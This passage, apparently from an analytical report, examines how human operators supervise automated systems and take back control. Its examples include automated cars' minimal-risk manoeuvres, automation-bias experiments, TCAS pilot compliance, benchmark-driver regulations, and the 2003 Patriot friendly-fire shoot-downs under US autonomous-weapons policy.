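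The manoeuvre also affects whether drivers intervene. A driver whose car stops on a motorway faces fast traffic from behind and then has to get moving again. On the closed track, nothing was coming from behind. In the braking condition there, the car also stopped in front of the box, but only one of 16 drivers intervened. That driver steered round it, as Karakaya's participants usually wanted to do.

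Several other differences could have contributed. Crashing a simulator has no physical consequences, which may make people more willing to attempt a risky swerve. The drivers on the track knew that someone in the back seat could take control in an emergency. They were also older, averaging 54, compared with 26 in both simulator experiments. In the display experiment, each participant had to practise intervening once during training, which may have made intervening seem normal.

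Trust may be part of the explanation, but the track study did not measure it. *Do you trust me?* infers from drivers' inaction that they trusted the car, citing earlier research linking the two. The inference is reasonable, but it is not independent evidence that trust caused the inaction. In the display experiment, trust made up nearly half of the reasons for not intervening, while distraction and lack of time made up 38%.

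The simulator results are probably a better guide to the situation on real motorways, and the track results to the physical experience. A track experiment with traffic behind the car and an announced stop would help to separate the effects of the situation from those of the physical experience.

### Getting back into traffic

When the manoeuvre ends in a standstill, the car is still on the motorway, beside or behind an obstacle. In both of Karakaya's experiments with automatic stops, the driver then had to continue manually.

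After a stop in the lane, all but one of the drivers pulled left into the middle lane instead of passing the obstacle along the empty hard shoulder. Some moved into the middle lane even after the car had stopped on the shoulder, which meant crossing two lanes from a standstill. German drivers learn to use the shoulder only in an emergency, and the drivers in the study apparently did not regard this as one.

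Pulling out from a standstill is dangerous because the approaching traffic is moving much faster. A car that accelerates steadily at 2 m/s² needs 15 seconds to reach 108 km/h, the speed of the middle lane in the blocking experiment. In that time, a car approaching from behind at a constant 108 km/h gains 225 metres on it. The driver needs a gap at least that long, or has to rely on others to brake.

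Karakaya reports that most drivers avoided the shoulder when they rejoined traffic. This was truer of the blocking experiment than of the display experiment, where the car always aimed for the shoulder. In the occupied-lane situation, drivers later passed the obstacle through the middle lane in 10 of 29 cases with the recommendations and 5 of 26 with the basic display. Where the car stops may therefore influence how the driver drives off. Drivers might also be more careful on a real road, where fast traffic is more frightening. Karakaya recommends that the car help drivers rejoin traffic, but none of the four studies tested such help.

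### Taking back a task after a long spell of automation

A driver who has spent 20 minutes on a tablet still knows how to drive, but an operator who has relied on automation for longer, or who never had much practice, may find the task itself harder. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) with 56 engineering students who supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something failed, the students had to identify the fault, order the right repair and keep the oxygen and other values stable until it was complete.

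The students completed five 40-minute blocks, all working manually in the first and last. In the middle three, one group continued manually and each of the other groups had a different aid. The simplest aid diagnosed the fault, the next also listed what to do, and the most automated one carried out the whole response once the student approved it (management by consent).

All three aids raised the share of correct diagnoses to about 100%, compared with 91% for the manual group. Students with the most automated aid were the fastest, correctly identifying a fault in 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 for students with the other two. Every aid made the same diagnoses, so this group must have accepted them sooner. For the most complicated faults, these students also skipped more of the steps needed to verify the diagnosis.

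When the aids were no longer available, students still diagnosed faults as well as before, and faster than in the first block. Students who had kept the system stable manually in the middle blocks were better at it in the last block than in the first, but those whose aid had done it for them became slightly worse.

This difference was barely statistically significant, and only after Manzey and colleagues merged the two groups with simpler aids. It may also reflect a lack of practice more than a loss of skill. The students had learned the task the day before and were still improving, so those with the most automated aid missed two hours of training that the others got. An experienced operator would have less to learn but might lose more skill over months of automation, which a one-day experiment cannot measure.

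Earlier studies found different effects. Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Endsley and Kiris in which people made decisions more slowly after using an automated planning aid, especially one that acted with their consent. They also cite Lorenz and colleagues (2002), who used essentially the same life-support task and found that people whose aid acted unless they vetoed it coped better with a complete breakdown than people whose aid only gave advice. The veto group had spent more time checking the diagnoses, perhaps because they had nothing else to do during the fixed veto period. Manzey and colleagues later cite the same experiment in support of medium automation, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

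Taking back control also depends on recognising that the automation is wrong. Near the end of the fourth block, each aid gave its first false diagnosis. Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid followed the false diagnosis, although all had been warned that the aid was not perfect. In the manual group, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Students made the error about equally often with all three aids, so keeping people involved in the manual work did not protect them from it.

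Eleven of these 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was false. But they spent no longer on each reading than usual, while students who caught the error slowed down when the numbers did not fit.

A second experiment, with 88 students and only the most automated aid, examined this more closely. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a false diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student had to report what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had not checked all the necessary readings, and only one had understood that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. The other four had opened all the necessary readings but could not report them correctly, because checking had become a routine in which they no longer read the numbers.

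Students who had seen the aid fail once at the start of the session were less likely to accept the false diagnosis. Of these students, 2 of 44 accepted it, compared with 9 of 44 who had never seen the aid fail. Students who saw an early failure regained their initial trust after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they still checked nearly everything. Including a few realistic failures in training therefore looks like an easy way to reduce this error, at least for failures that resemble those in the training.

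### Losing track of what the automation is doing

Operators who take back a task competently can still make a mode error by acting on a false belief about which functions are automatic. The driver who expected a pedal to return control during Cortez and colleagues' automatic stop was close to making one.

Standards for automated cars may encourage this confusion. Karakaya cites research by Homans and colleagues (2020) that drivers think in terms of three levels of automation, not SAE's six. They group Level 2, where the driver must watch the road continuously, with Level 3, where the driver need not. They also group Level 4 with Level 5. Minimal risk manoeuvres occur at Levels 3 and 4, which drivers place in different groups, so a driver may not know who is responsible during one.

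In Air Force experiments described by Ruff and Calhoun, operators controlling several unmanned aircraft showed signs of mode errors when two related tasks had different levels of automation. The operators first assigned new targets to the aircraft and then rerouted the aircraft to reach them, with either low or high automation for each task. They completed both tasks faster when the levels were similar than when they differed. In a follow-up with a heavier workload, operators again did better on several tasks when the levels were similar.

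Ruff and Calhoun take this as evidence that operators lose track of the automation when its level varies from task to task. That is plausible, but the effort of switching between two ways of working could also slow operators down, even if they always know which one applies. To identify mode errors directly, a researcher would need to record actions that make sense only under the wrong setting, or stop the simulation and ask the operator what is automated at that moment.

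A fallback can split control between the operator and the software without the operator's involvement. If an operator misses a request about one aircraft's route, the software may take over that route while the operator remains responsible for everything else. An operator who did not notice the request may not notice the change either. Displaying the current mode clearly may not be enough to prevent confusion. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) in which pilots looked at the mode indicator and still made a mode error. A display that requires the operator to do something different in each mode would be harder to overlook than a label.

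## Judging the automatic action against human judgement

When a system carries out its plan unless the operator responds, the operator decides only the requests they answer, and the automation decides the rest. Judging this arrangement requires knowing how often each is right, which in turn requires a standard for the right decision. For many supervised tasks, the only standard available is another human judgement.

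### Accuracy on the requests that nobody answers

Let m be the share of requests that the operator misses, h the operator's accuracy on the requests that get an answer, and a the automation's accuracy on the ones that do not. The accuracy of the whole arrangement is then

S = (1 − m)h + m·a

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator misses 10% of requests and is right on 95% of the others, and that the automation is right on 97% of all requests in testing. If the automation is right on only 80% of the requests that the operator misses, then a is 0.80 and S = 0.855 + 0.080 = 0.935, or 6.5 errors per hundred requests. A designer who used the test figure of 0.97 for a would get S = 0.855 + 0.097 = 0.952 and expect 4.8 errors per hundred, so the system would make about a third more errors than the designer expected.

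In this example, the automation would make 30 errors if it decided all 1,000 requests alone, and 20 of them would fall among the 100 requests that the operator misses. Errors may well be less strongly concentrated in practice, but there are good reasons to expect some concentration. Operators miss more requests when they are busy, and busy periods often involve crowded or unusual situations that software also handles badly. A proposal that is hard to assess takes longer to answer, so it is more likely to time out. Fog can obscure the operator's and the automation's camera images at once.

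Researchers found a related effect when they simulated dangerous encounters between airliners. Pilots are less likely to follow a collision alert in some encounters than in others, and a simulation that used the average probability of following the alert for every encounter underestimated the risk of collision.

Missed requests are not always harder than answered ones. If the operator missed a request because they were on the telephone, the automation should do about as well as usual. Under management by exception, an operator may also stay silent because the proposal is obviously right, and the automation would then be more accurate than average. A designer who can separate these causes in the logs should measure *a* for each.

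In the example, the automation would be right 97% of the time on its own, compared with 93.5% when it works with the operator. On the 900 answered requests, the operator makes 45 errors and the automation would have made 10. Removing the operator would therefore improve accuracy. It could still be a mistake, because accuracy weights every error equally and an operator who makes more errors may still prevent the worst ones.

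We also can't tell from h how well the operator would have done on the missed requests with more time. Experts could estimate this by reviewing those requests later without a deadline. If they were right on 85% of them, the loss caused by acting at the deadline would be m(0.85 − 0.80), or half a percentage point. Most of the automation's errors on missed requests would then be due to the difficulty of the cases rather than the absence of a human.

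### When acting on silence beats holding

The earlier condition for choosing between consent and exception can also be written as the accuracy that the automation needs on missed requests. Let B be the benefit of a right action and H the harm of a wrong one, both measured relative to holding. Acting on silence gains aB − (1 − a)H on average, so it beats holding when

a > H / (B + H)

If a wrong action does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, then H = 99B and the threshold is 99B / (B + 99B) = 0.99.

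| Harm of a wrong action, as a multiple of the benefit of a right one | Accuracy needed on missed requests |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |

Using the automation's overall accuracy to decide whether it should act when the operator doesn't respond can reverse the decision. At an overall accuracy of 97%, acting is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong action (H) is less than about 32 times the benefit of a right one (B). If accuracy on missed requests is only 80%, H must be less than 4 times B. With H = 10B, the designer would expect an average gain of 0.67B per missed request but would get an average loss of 1.2B.

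High thresholds are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that the automatic action is correct for more than 99% of missed requests, a tester needs to see it act correctly on 299 in a row. If operators miss a tenth of requests, the test takes about 3,000 requests under realistic conditions.

The system can act on some missed requests and hold on others. Suppose it is 95% accurate on half of them and 65% accurate on the other half, and can tell which is which. With H = 5B, the threshold for acting is about 83%. Acting on all missed requests would lose 0.2B per request on average, but acting on the more reliable half and holding on the rest would gain 0.35B. This works only if the software accurately estimates its own reliability on missed requests, which may be where its estimates are worst.

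### How much the human contributes

A system can be accurate even if its operator has almost no effect on what it does. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a measure of that effect, which they call causal responsibility. The term refers to a person's actual influence on the outcome, not duty or legal liability.

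The measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a system that classifies something and a person who then decides what to do,

Responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

In this formula, H is entropy, Z is the action taken and Y is the system's classification. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before the classification is known, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The score is 0 if the person always follows the system, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the classification gives no information about the action.

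Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure on 60 students who played factory inspectors. Each item was a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer. A red or green signal showed the system's classification, and the student accepted or rejected the item. Students gained one point for a correct decision, lost one point for rejecting a good item, and lost two points for accepting a defective one. Rejecting a defective item therefore scored 3 points more than accepting it, and rejecting a good item scored 2 points less. By the threshold rule above, students should have rejected an item if its chance of being defective was above 2 / (3 + 2), or 40%.

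In one condition, the system was right on about 87% of items, while a student judging by eye alone would have been right on about 69%. The predicted responsibility can be worked out in four steps:

1. Since 40% of the items are defective, the system shows red for 42.5% of them. A red item has an 82% chance of being defective and a green one a 9% chance.
2. An ideal student overrules the system only when the rectangle's length is strong evidence against it. This student accepts 1.9% of red items and rejects 1.3% of green ones.
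3. The uncertainty about the student's decision is 0.983 bits beforehand and 0.116 bits once the colour is known.
4. Responsibility is 0.116 / 0.983, or 12%.

The ideal student overrules the system on about 1.6% of all items, which improves accuracy only from 87.5% to 87.8%. The real students scored 46% on responsibility but did worse than the system would have done alone. Their ability to tell the two kinds of item apart corresponds to about 84% accuracy, so they contributed more than they should have by overruling a system that was better than they were. A high responsibility score therefore doesn't show that the human improves the result.

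Douer and Meyer apply the same model to a weapon and conclude that a person in the loop and a person on the loop can have the same responsibility. In their model, the person considers every case and has the final word, so it doesn't matter whether they have to press a button or can remain passive. However, the model ignores time and assumes that nobody ever misses a request.

The two arrangements give different results once the inspection example includes missed requests. Suppose the ideal student misses 10% of items at random. If the default is to follow the system's verdict, responsibility falls from 12% to about 11%. If the default is to let the item pass, it rises to about 29%, because unanswered red items now go through and the system's verdict no longer predicts what happens to them. The formula attributes this extra uncertainty to the human, although it arises only because the student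 was not paying attention. For systems with a response window, the measure would need to separate decisions from omissions.

An investigator of a single accident has no distribution of past decisions from which to calculate entropy. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore score how reasonable a person's choice was, given what that person knew. The score is e^(U − U*), where U is the expected value of the chosen action and U* that of the best one. A choice one unit worse than the best scores 0.37. The same choice measured in units a tenth the size would score almost zero, so an investigator would have to fix the scale before looking at the case.

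Douer and Meyer set the human contribution at zero when the system alone decides and acts, as when a car brakes without the driver's involvement. Zero is less obviously right for a fallback, where the operator did not choose the action but could have prevented it. It fits an operator who was asleep better than one who read the request and let it expire.

A low score is also compatible with good oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. An operator who has all four and supervises a very good system will rarely need to intervene.

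### The competent and careful driver

To calculate any of these accuracies, someone has to decide which actions were right. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses a human driver as the standard in conditions that its other rules do not specify. The car must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful" driver who is trying to minimise the risks. An annex provides two computer models of such a driver as guidance. A tester simulates a dangerous situation, such as another car cutting in, with one of the models driving. If the model avoids a collision, the collision counts as preventable and the automated car should avoid it too; otherwise, a crash by the automated car is excusable.

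One of the models has fixed reaction times. It detects a cut-in when the other car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, then allows 0.4 seconds for risk perception and another 0.75 seconds before braking starts. It brakes hard only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. The other model uses fuzzy logic, which treats danger as a matter of degree. It predicts whether the two paths will cross, then brakes gently for a distant risk and harder for an imminent one.

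*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) compared both models with human drivers. The researchers reconstructed 38 near-crashes from video and other data recorded in volunteers' cars in the United States. In each case, another car had cut in and the driver had braked in time. The researchers then removed the driver's braking and let each model respond instead.

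| | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Timing compared with the driver | Later in 27 of 34 | Earlier in 28 of 38 |
| Median difference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash, so the fixed-delay model failed in 3 of the 24 events where braking was needed. With so few cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways quickly, which is a predictable weakness of a fixed delay. In the 1.15 seconds before the model brakes, a car drifting at 0.5 metres per second moves about 0.6 metres sideways, while one swerving at 1.5 metres per second moves 1.7 metres. The regulation's method would have classed these three crashes as unpreventable, although an ordinary driver had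 avoided each of them.

The fuzzy model, by contrast, can brake too readily. It sometimes braked for small movements that were probably normal drifting within a lane, and once for a vehicle two lanes away. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the human. A model that slows down this early may avoid a collision that no real driver would have foreseen, which sets a stricter standard than the regulation describes.

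The drivers in the recordings are also an imperfect standard. Two-thirds were under 35, and nobody had selected them for skill. The researchers found most of the events because the driver had braked or swerved hard, so the data probably leave out careful drivers who slowed down early enough to avoid doing so. Some of the fuzzy model's early braking may therefore be what a careful driver would do. The evidence against the fixed-delay model is stronger, because a competent driver should do at least as well as these drivers did. Olleja and colleagues did exclude drivers who had steered away or whose distraction had contributed to the event, so the comparison is with attentive people who chose to brake.

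The two adjectives can also conflict. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as recognising risks in time and "competent" as driving very well in critical situations, and warns that an overly careful reference driver would make automated cars too hesitant. Regulation 157 gives no guidance for cases where its models' results differ, so a cut-in that only the fuzzy model can avoid is preventable under that model but not under the other. Drivers' preferences wouldn't settle which result to use, since the people in Karakaya's survey disagreed about which manoeuvre was safest.

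Companies face the same choice when they test their own cars. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares Waymo's cars with a simulated driver who always has their eyes on the road. Waymo itself decides how strict the test is by setting this driver's response time. It assumes a shorter response time in conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users than in conflicts with other vehicles, so the cars must meet a stricter standard around the people whom a collision would hurt most.

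*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) finds that the estimated chance of preventing a collision depends strongly on the choice of driver model. It also points out that an automated car can match a skilled driver's average collision rate across a category of situations and still crash in some that the driver would have handled, as long as it does better in others. A comparison of averages may therefore not satisfy the victims of those crashes.

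The idea of the benchmark driver is spreading despite these problems. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require an automated car to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes an official who expects the rules to come into force in January 2027.

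The benchmark assumes an attentive driver, but a car that has issued a take-over request may have to deal with a cut-in while the person in the driving seat is still looking at a tablet. The car can therefore fall short of the benchmark and still do much better than that person would have.

### Unwanted recoveries from a dive

Combat pilots sometimes fly close to the ground on purpose, so an automatic ground collision avoidance system can't treat every low pass as an emergency. The US Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with one in 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. It acts at almost the last moment when recovery is possible, rolling the aircraft upright and pulling up before returning control to the pilot. The pilot can also override it.

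The pilot's judgement is the standard for an automatic recovery, which is a nuisance if the pilot was aware of the ground and would have pulled up in time. Test pilots judge this during development by flying at terrain and reporting whether the system acted too early, and pilots in service judge it after real activations. The designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was not to impede the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions.

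This order seems to contradict the threshold formula because the formula leaves out how pilots react to unwanted recoveries. If a crash is 1,000 times worse than an unwanted recovery, H is B/1000, and under the formula the system should act whenever the chance that the pilot needs help is above about 0.1%, which would mean frequent early recoveries. But pilots who find the system intrusive may stop trusting it or switch it off, and then it prevents no crashes.

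Waiting also makes a pilot's lack of input better evidence that an automatic recovery is needed. As an invented example, suppose that the pilot is unconscious or unaware of the ground in one of every 10,000 dives. Two seconds before the last possible recovery, perhaps one alert pilot in 100 has not yet pulled up. If the system acted then, only about 1% of its recoveries would be necessary. At the last moment, perhaps only one alert pilot in 100,000 has still not pulled up, and about 91% of the recoveries would be necessary. Missed inputs can be easier to interpret here than in ordinary cases because the late default gives nearly every capable pilot time to act first.

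Pilots differ in how close to the ground they are willy to fly, so a recovery that one pilot considers necessary can seem like a nuisance to another. A trigger set for the average pilot would annoy many of the bolder ones. Triggering the recovery later than even a bold pilot would normally pull up avoids most of this disagreement but leaves less margin for errors in the map or the predicted path.

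Pilots' reports are still imperfect evidence, because a pilot who was about to react too late may sincerely believe there was enough time. Recordings of the controls can show whether the pilot had already begun to pull up, but not what the pilot would have done half a second later.

### Pilots who do not follow collision alerts

Airline pilots are supposed to follow a TCAS resolution advisory to climb or descend. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends following the advisory even if it conflicts with an instruction from air traffic control. The systems on two aircraft coordinate their advisories, so it is dangerous if only one crew complies. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend when its advisory was to climb. Kenny and Fern say the US rules allow pilots to disregard an advisory only if they can see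 the other aircraft and keep clear of it.

In practice, pilots often do not comply with TCAS advisories. *TCAS Operational Performance Assessment in the U.S. National Airspace* (Olson and Olszta, 2010) describes a US programme that collects the advisories aircraft transmit automatically and matches them with surveillance data. Kenny and Fern report that Olson and Olszta found compliance rates of 41% to 59%, and also cite an experiment by Pritchett and Hansman (1997) in which about 61% of pilots complied within five seconds.

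European figures are similar or lower. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022) used radar recordings from the core of European airspace and concluded that pilots often fly advisories incorrectly. It classed only 38% of advisories as followed, and in 58% of cases pilots did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. The share followed was much higher 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots still flew almost a third incorrectly and the share of excessive reactions had doubled. According to *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, choosing between the two assessment methods may require onboard recordings, which are rarely available for commercial and legal reasons.

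The result therefore depends on when and how strictly the analyst measures the response. TCAS assumes that the pilot begins to respond after 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of a quarter of gravity. A pilot who starts to climb after 8 seconds would comply under a loose measure but not under one that applies the 5-second assumption. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, report that pilots were in compliance for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68% of runs.

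None of these rates measures how good the pilots' judgement is, because non-compliance includes pilots who reacted slowly, made a mistake or could see that the other aircraft was no threat. Some advisories also seem unnecessary to the pilots who receive them. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) examines advisories between aircraft that were 500 or 1,000 feet apart vertically, which are normal distances in controlled airspace. A pilot who ignores such an advisory breaks the rule, but may be right that no collision would have occurred.

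It would therefore be a mistake to use 41% to 59% as h in the joint accuracy formula, because these figures measure how often pilots follow the automation's advisories. An aircraft that followed every advisory automatically would depart from what pilots now do in roughly half of cases. To find out how often the change would be an improvement, an analyst would have to reconstruct each encounter and calculate how close the aircraft would have come with and without the manoeuvre.

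The rule settles disagreements in advance, so pilots do not have to make such a calculation in the cockpit. If the pilot, the controller and TCAS disagree, the crew follows TCAS unless the pilot can see the other aircraft. This is sensible when there are only seconds to decide and both crews need to act consistently, even if the advisory is sometimes unnecessary.

However, automatic execution may not end the disagreement. Pritchett and Fleming found that an automatic response increased full compliance but greatly reduced compliance with crossing climbs, where an aircraft must climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Climbing towards the traffic looks dangerous, so pilots may have been more inclined to intervene when the aircraft began to do it by itself. In the same research, training was effective, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Explaining crossing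 climbs to pilots beforehand may therefore be more useful than showing them more information during the climb.

### Experts who disagree about the right answer

Better data could in principle settle many arguments about drivers and pilots, because a collision either happens or does not. Some decisions have no such test, such as whom to treat first when there are too few medics for the casualties. Experienced people who agree on the facts may still disagree about the choice. Tactical plans, such as those in the US Air Force's battle-management trial, are difficult to judge for the same reason.

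In 2022, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced In the Moment, a programme to study automated decisions of this kind, with medical triage as its test case. Its researchers do not assume each situation has one right answer. They describe human decision-makers by attributes that influence their choices, such as how much risk they accept, and measure how closely an algorithm's choices match those of a particular person or group. Experts then review records of decisions without knowing whether a human or an algorithm made them, and say whether they would delegate to that decision-maker.

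An action therefore counts as right if it agrees with the judgement of someone the expert trusts. This is more honest than inventing a correct answer, but agreement is easy to misinterpret. Suppose 60% of experts would treat patient A first and 40% would treat patient B first. Two experts chosen at random would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). An algorithm that always picks A would agree with a random expert 60% of the time. That is more often than experts agree with each other, but only because the algorithm always picks the majority's choice.

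Trying to match a particular person's choice avoids this problem and suits a fallback well. If a medic does not answer in time, the system could try to choose what that medic would have chosen. In the joint accuracy formula, a would be the probability of a match. In the example, defaulting to the majority's choice would match an unknown medic 60% of the time, so a would be 0.6. If the system could predict the individual medic's choice with 90% accuracy, a would be 0.9.

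Someone has to decide whose judgement the system should imitate. The medic on duty knows the situation, but a hospital or a military command may want the same priorities at every site. An algorithm that imitates the medic also copies that medic's mistakes. Expert approval cannot rule out such mistakes, because experts may be willing to delegate to a decision-maker who shares their blind spots.

Disagreement among experts may matter less when holding is the worst option. If treating either patient immediately is better than leaving both untreated, neither choice is a wrong action as the threshold formula defines it, and the system should act when no one responds, even if the experts are evenly split. But experts can also split evenly because a case is difficult and half of them are badly wrong. Researchers would need to know what happened to the patients to tell these situations apart.

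## How weapons revert to automated functions, and the rules on it

An enemy missile can arrive before anyone has approved launching an interceptor, and jamming can cut a drone off from its operator mid-attack. Armed forces handle both problems by making some decisions in advance and automating the rest. How much control people keep depends on what they decided beforehand, what was left for the weapon to determine when it acted, and how much time they had to stop it.

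### Supervised air defence and drones that lose their link

An air and missile defence system tracks objects with radar, classifies them and guides interceptors to the hostile ones. Some systems can fire at whatever they classify as hostile unless a supervisor stops them, an arrangement called management by exception. Before any object appears, people choose the area to defend, the types of target and the criteria for recognising them. When an object appears, the supervisor has to judge whether the system has classified it correctly.

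The operator of an attack drone chooses an individual target, typically through the drone's camera. On some drones, software then tracks the target, so the drone can still hit it if jamming cuts the link to the operator. Without the link, such a drone carries out the operator's last order by default.

| | Supervised air defence | Drone that continues after losing its link |
|---|---|---|
| Decided beforehand | The area, the types of target, the recognition criteria and the use of automatic engagement | The individual target and the order to attack it |
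| Still open | Whether this object is really hostile | Whether the drone is still following the right target, and whether the attack is still justified |
| Who can stop the attack | The supervisor | Nobody, unless the link returns |
| Time to intervene | From classification to launch, sometimes only seconds | None after the link fails |
| What silence may mean | Agreement, overload or inattention | Nothing about the operator's wishes |

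It is unclear which arrangement leaves more to the machine. The air defence supervisor can stop an attack on a target that no person chose, while the drone operator chose the target but can no longer stop the attack. The operator's decision can also go out of date while the drone is flying. If the link fails 1 km from a parked lorry and the drone flies at 25 metres per second, nobody can stop the attack during the last 40 seconds, even if a child walks up to the lorry.

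Some drones might instead look for a new target after losing the link. No person would have chosen that target or be able to stop the attack, so treating such a drone as a variant of the one in the table would be misleading.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force inquiry, which ran alongside US Army investigations and shared information with them.

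The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. It seemed to be coming straight at them. An electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically, got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

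The classification was wrong for two main reasons. The criteria in the Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado happened to match them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had also failed, most likely because it had lost power, and nothing in the cockpit warned the crew of this.

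The inquiry lists the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery had no direct connection to its battalion headquarters because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. A Patriot can engage targets automatically, but according to the inquiry the crew launched this missile. That is closest to level 5 on the ten-level scale, since the computer supplied a classification and people acted on it. The missile did not launch by default after a response window ran out.

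The Tornado case is therefore evidence about how people accept a wrong classification, and only indirect evidence about fallbacks. The Patriot would not fire unless the crew acted, so waiting was safe for the Tornado, and the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. To the crew, however, waiting seemed to mean letting a missile hit them. Under automatic engagement, the Patriot would have fired if they had done nothing.

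Their training made waiting even less likely, because Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but on generic threats, with little practice at identifying those specific to Iraq or spotting false alarms. John Hawley, the US Army psychologist who co-wrote the air defence primer, studied the shoot-downs and blamed both uncritical trust in the automation and training that did not prepare crews to supervise it.

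A crew that knows how rare the threat is can reasonably distrust even a good classifier. Suppose that friendly aircraft make 10,000 return flights, that the IFF fails on 1% of them, and that one in 50 of those aircraft briefly matches the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. That gives two false alarms. If the enemy fires one real missile in the same period, only one of the three missile symbols the crew sees is correct, although the system has misclassified just 0.02% of the friendly aircraft. These numbers are invented, but the same effect occurs whenever friendly aircraft greatly outnumber the threat.

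Better information could also have helped. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that the Tornado was one of a pair and that the other aircraft had a working IFF. A battery crew who knew this would have been more likely to override the automatic classification. The inquiry also criticises the battery for lacking the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. It is less clear how much those codes would have helped, because an IFF without power might not have answered in any mode.

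The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament in a written statement that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and that no single cause was to blame. Aviation Week's *Pentagon Clears Patriot Crews in Friendly-fire Shoot-downs* reports that US officials exonerated the operators. This is troubling for anyone who relies on a human in the loop, because a trained crew made the decision within the rules and still killed two allies.

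In early April, a Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that the system had again mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile. In a third incident, a US jet fired on a Patriot radar.

The crew's role in the F/A-18 case is less clear. The AI Incident Database, which lists The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) among its reports on the shoot-downs, describes a misclassification followed by approval to fire. The summary is too short to show whether "approval" means that someone decided to shoot at this particular track or that someone gave an order that allowed a system already in automatic mode to fire. The first would resemble the Tornado case. The second would be much closer to a fallback, because people would have set the conditions and left the final step to the machine.

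Misidentification remains a problem. In December 2024, a US Navy ship mistook a US Super Hornet for a Houthi missile and shot it down over the Red Sea, according to New Lines Magazine. Both people on board ejected safely. Misidentification alone does not show that the weapon fired automatically, either in this case or in the Tornado's.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons dates from 2012. Its current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" sets no fixed minimum. A 2018 US government paper called it a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon.

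The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack. In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, calls the human-in-the-loop requirement a myth. He also rejects the belief that the directive bans autonomous weapons, and suggests dropping the term "loop" because it causes confusion. His criticism is fair for missiles that guide themselves after launch, because their operators choose the target but have no further role. The loop terms are still useful for describing who can do what at a given moment, as long as nobody mistakes them for legal categories.

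The directive's own categories depend on who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone that flies on to its operator's chosen target belongs here.
- An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further input once someone has activated it.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also lets the operator intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Air defence in automatic mode fits this definition if the supervisor really can intervene in time.

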